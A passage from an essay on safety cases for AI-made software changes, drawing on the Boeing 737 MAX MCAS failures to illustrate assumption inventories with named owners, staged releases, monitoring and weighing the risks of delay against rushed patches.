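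Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and correct it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement but not the sensor failure behind it (*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*, 2019). So the test pilots didn't face the other warnings a failed sensor sets off, such as a shaking control column. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

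Boeing first planned for MCAS to act only if the aircraft also measured a high g-force, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. It later extended MCAS to lower speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that the certification documents had not kept up with these changes, and that information about MCAS had reached separate groups in fragments, which made its effects hard to recognise. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general (2020) reported that FAA flight-test staff knew about the higher limit, but key certification engineers did not.

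A capable agent with access to all the documents could have noticed that one listed 0.6 and another 2.5, and asked why the simulator tests left out the warnings. Both checks would be valuable, and current models can easily do them. But the agent could not have learned from Boeing's files that a shop in Florida would miscalibrate a sensor, or how quickly an ordinary crew would react, because finding out required someone to inspect the sensor and test crews.

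### A safety case for changes that AI makes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. DO-178C has no such argument on its surface, but a US government report published through the FAA reconstructed the one it implies. For changes made by AI, the case should begin with an inventory of the assumptions the system depends on, each with a named owner. A few entries for MCAS might have looked like this:

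| Assumption | Possible owner | Check |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS moves the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time | Flight-control engineer | A program compares the limit in the software with the one in the safety analysis |
| A single false reading can't trigger MCAS | System safety engineer | Proof or fault analysis covering every sensor that MCAS uses |
| Crews respond within four seconds | Human-factors specialist | Simulator trials with ordinary crews and every warning active |
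| Repaired sensors read correctly | Maintenance manager | Test after installation, then monitoring for disagreement in flight |

The first check would have failed as soon as Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The second would have failed once Boeing dropped the g-force condition, because a single false angle reading could then trigger MCAS. Engineers can formalise assumptions like these and have a machine check them after every change, however quickly an agent writes code. The last two checks need people and equipment, and proof cannot replace them.

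An assumption's owner has to be able to block a change, as well as answer for the assumption afterwards. In the sepsis experiment, telling every coder that they were responsible for safety did not help, but giving one of them authority over the whole program did. In aviation, the owner's review would fit into the analysis the FAA already expects when developers modify approved software, which covers what the change affects and what they must verify again. With an inventory of assumptions, an agent could list the affected ones and send each to its owner before anyone accepts the change.

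No inventory will be complete, but a team can estimate how much is missing. Suppose an agent finds 80 assumptions, engineers working separately find 60, and 40 appear on both lists. The engineers' list contains half of what the agent found. If it also contains half of everything there is to find, the total is:

80 × 60 / 40 = 120

Together they have found 100, so about 20 are missing. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. The method underestimates if some assumptions are hard for everyone to find, so the team should treat 20 as a minimum.

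An agent could draft much of the safety case as well. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) warns that such drafts can be plausible but wrong, and that AI-generated evidence needs validation strict enough for the safety level it supports. Without that validation, a company could produce the safety case as quickly as the code and learn nothing about whether the system is safe.

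Staged release helps with the assumptions that nobody listed. Suppose a hospital supplier has 10,000 infusion pumps, and a change introduces a fault that appears about once in every 1,000 days of use. If the supplier updates 100 pumps for a week, they will run for 700 days in total. The chance that the fault appears at least once is:

1 − e^(−0.7) ≈ 50%

If it updates all 10,000 pumps at once, it should expect about 70 failures in the same week. After a clean first week, it could update 1,000 pumps for a second week, and the fault would almost certainly appear while the other 9,000 were still on the old version. A fault that appears only under rare conditions could still go undetected, as Microsoft's dormant defect did for three months.

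Staged release works only if the supplier can return to the old version quickly. The supplier should practise this before the release and check that the old version can still read any data the new one has written. Staged release may not be possible for a space rocket, because the first flight depends fully on the new software. In that case, the team has to find the software's faults before launch.

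Monitoring should check the assumptions in the inventory. For example, recording how often two sensors disagree tests a stated assumption directly and may reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, whereas counting crashes reveals it too late. The safety case should also specify in advance which reading will stop the release and who has the authority to stop it, because an organisation that decides this only after a problem appears will be under pressure to carry on.

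### When delay is the greater danger

All of this takes time, and people can be harmed while they wait. EASA's paper acknowledges that some uses of AI reduce existing risks in ways that conventional methods can't. If Microsoft's results carried over to real emergency departments, delaying the system's use there for another year would leave many patients with a wrong diagnosis.

Whether to wait depends on how much harm the present system does and how much further testing would prevent. Suppose a patch for a known flaw has a 5% chance of causing a failure as bad as ten serious incidents, and another month of testing would cut that chance to 1%. On average, the testing would prevent:

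(0.05 − 0.01) × 10 = 0.4 incidents

The organisation should release the patch now if attackers are likely to cause two serious incidents through the unpatched flaw in that month, but keep testing if the expected number is only 0.1. The outages of November 2026 therefore don't show that organisations were wrong to hurry, even where rushed patches caused them.

The case for deploying quickly is strongest when the present harm is well measured, the new system's worst failure would do limited harm, and the organisation can undo the change. It is weak when the benefit is estimated from a benchmark and a failure could kill hundreds of people. An estimate of 0.4 incidents is of little use if nobody knows whether the chance of failure is 5% or 25%.

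When a deployed system has a dangerous fault, operators can often take it out of service until a fix has been checked, instead of rushing the fix or running the system without it. After the first 737 MAX crash, the aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a correction to its MCAS flight-control software. According to the House committee, an FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that without a correction there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A faster correction might have prevented the second crash, which came three months later. Grounding the aircraft would have prevented it and given Boeing time to check the new software properly.
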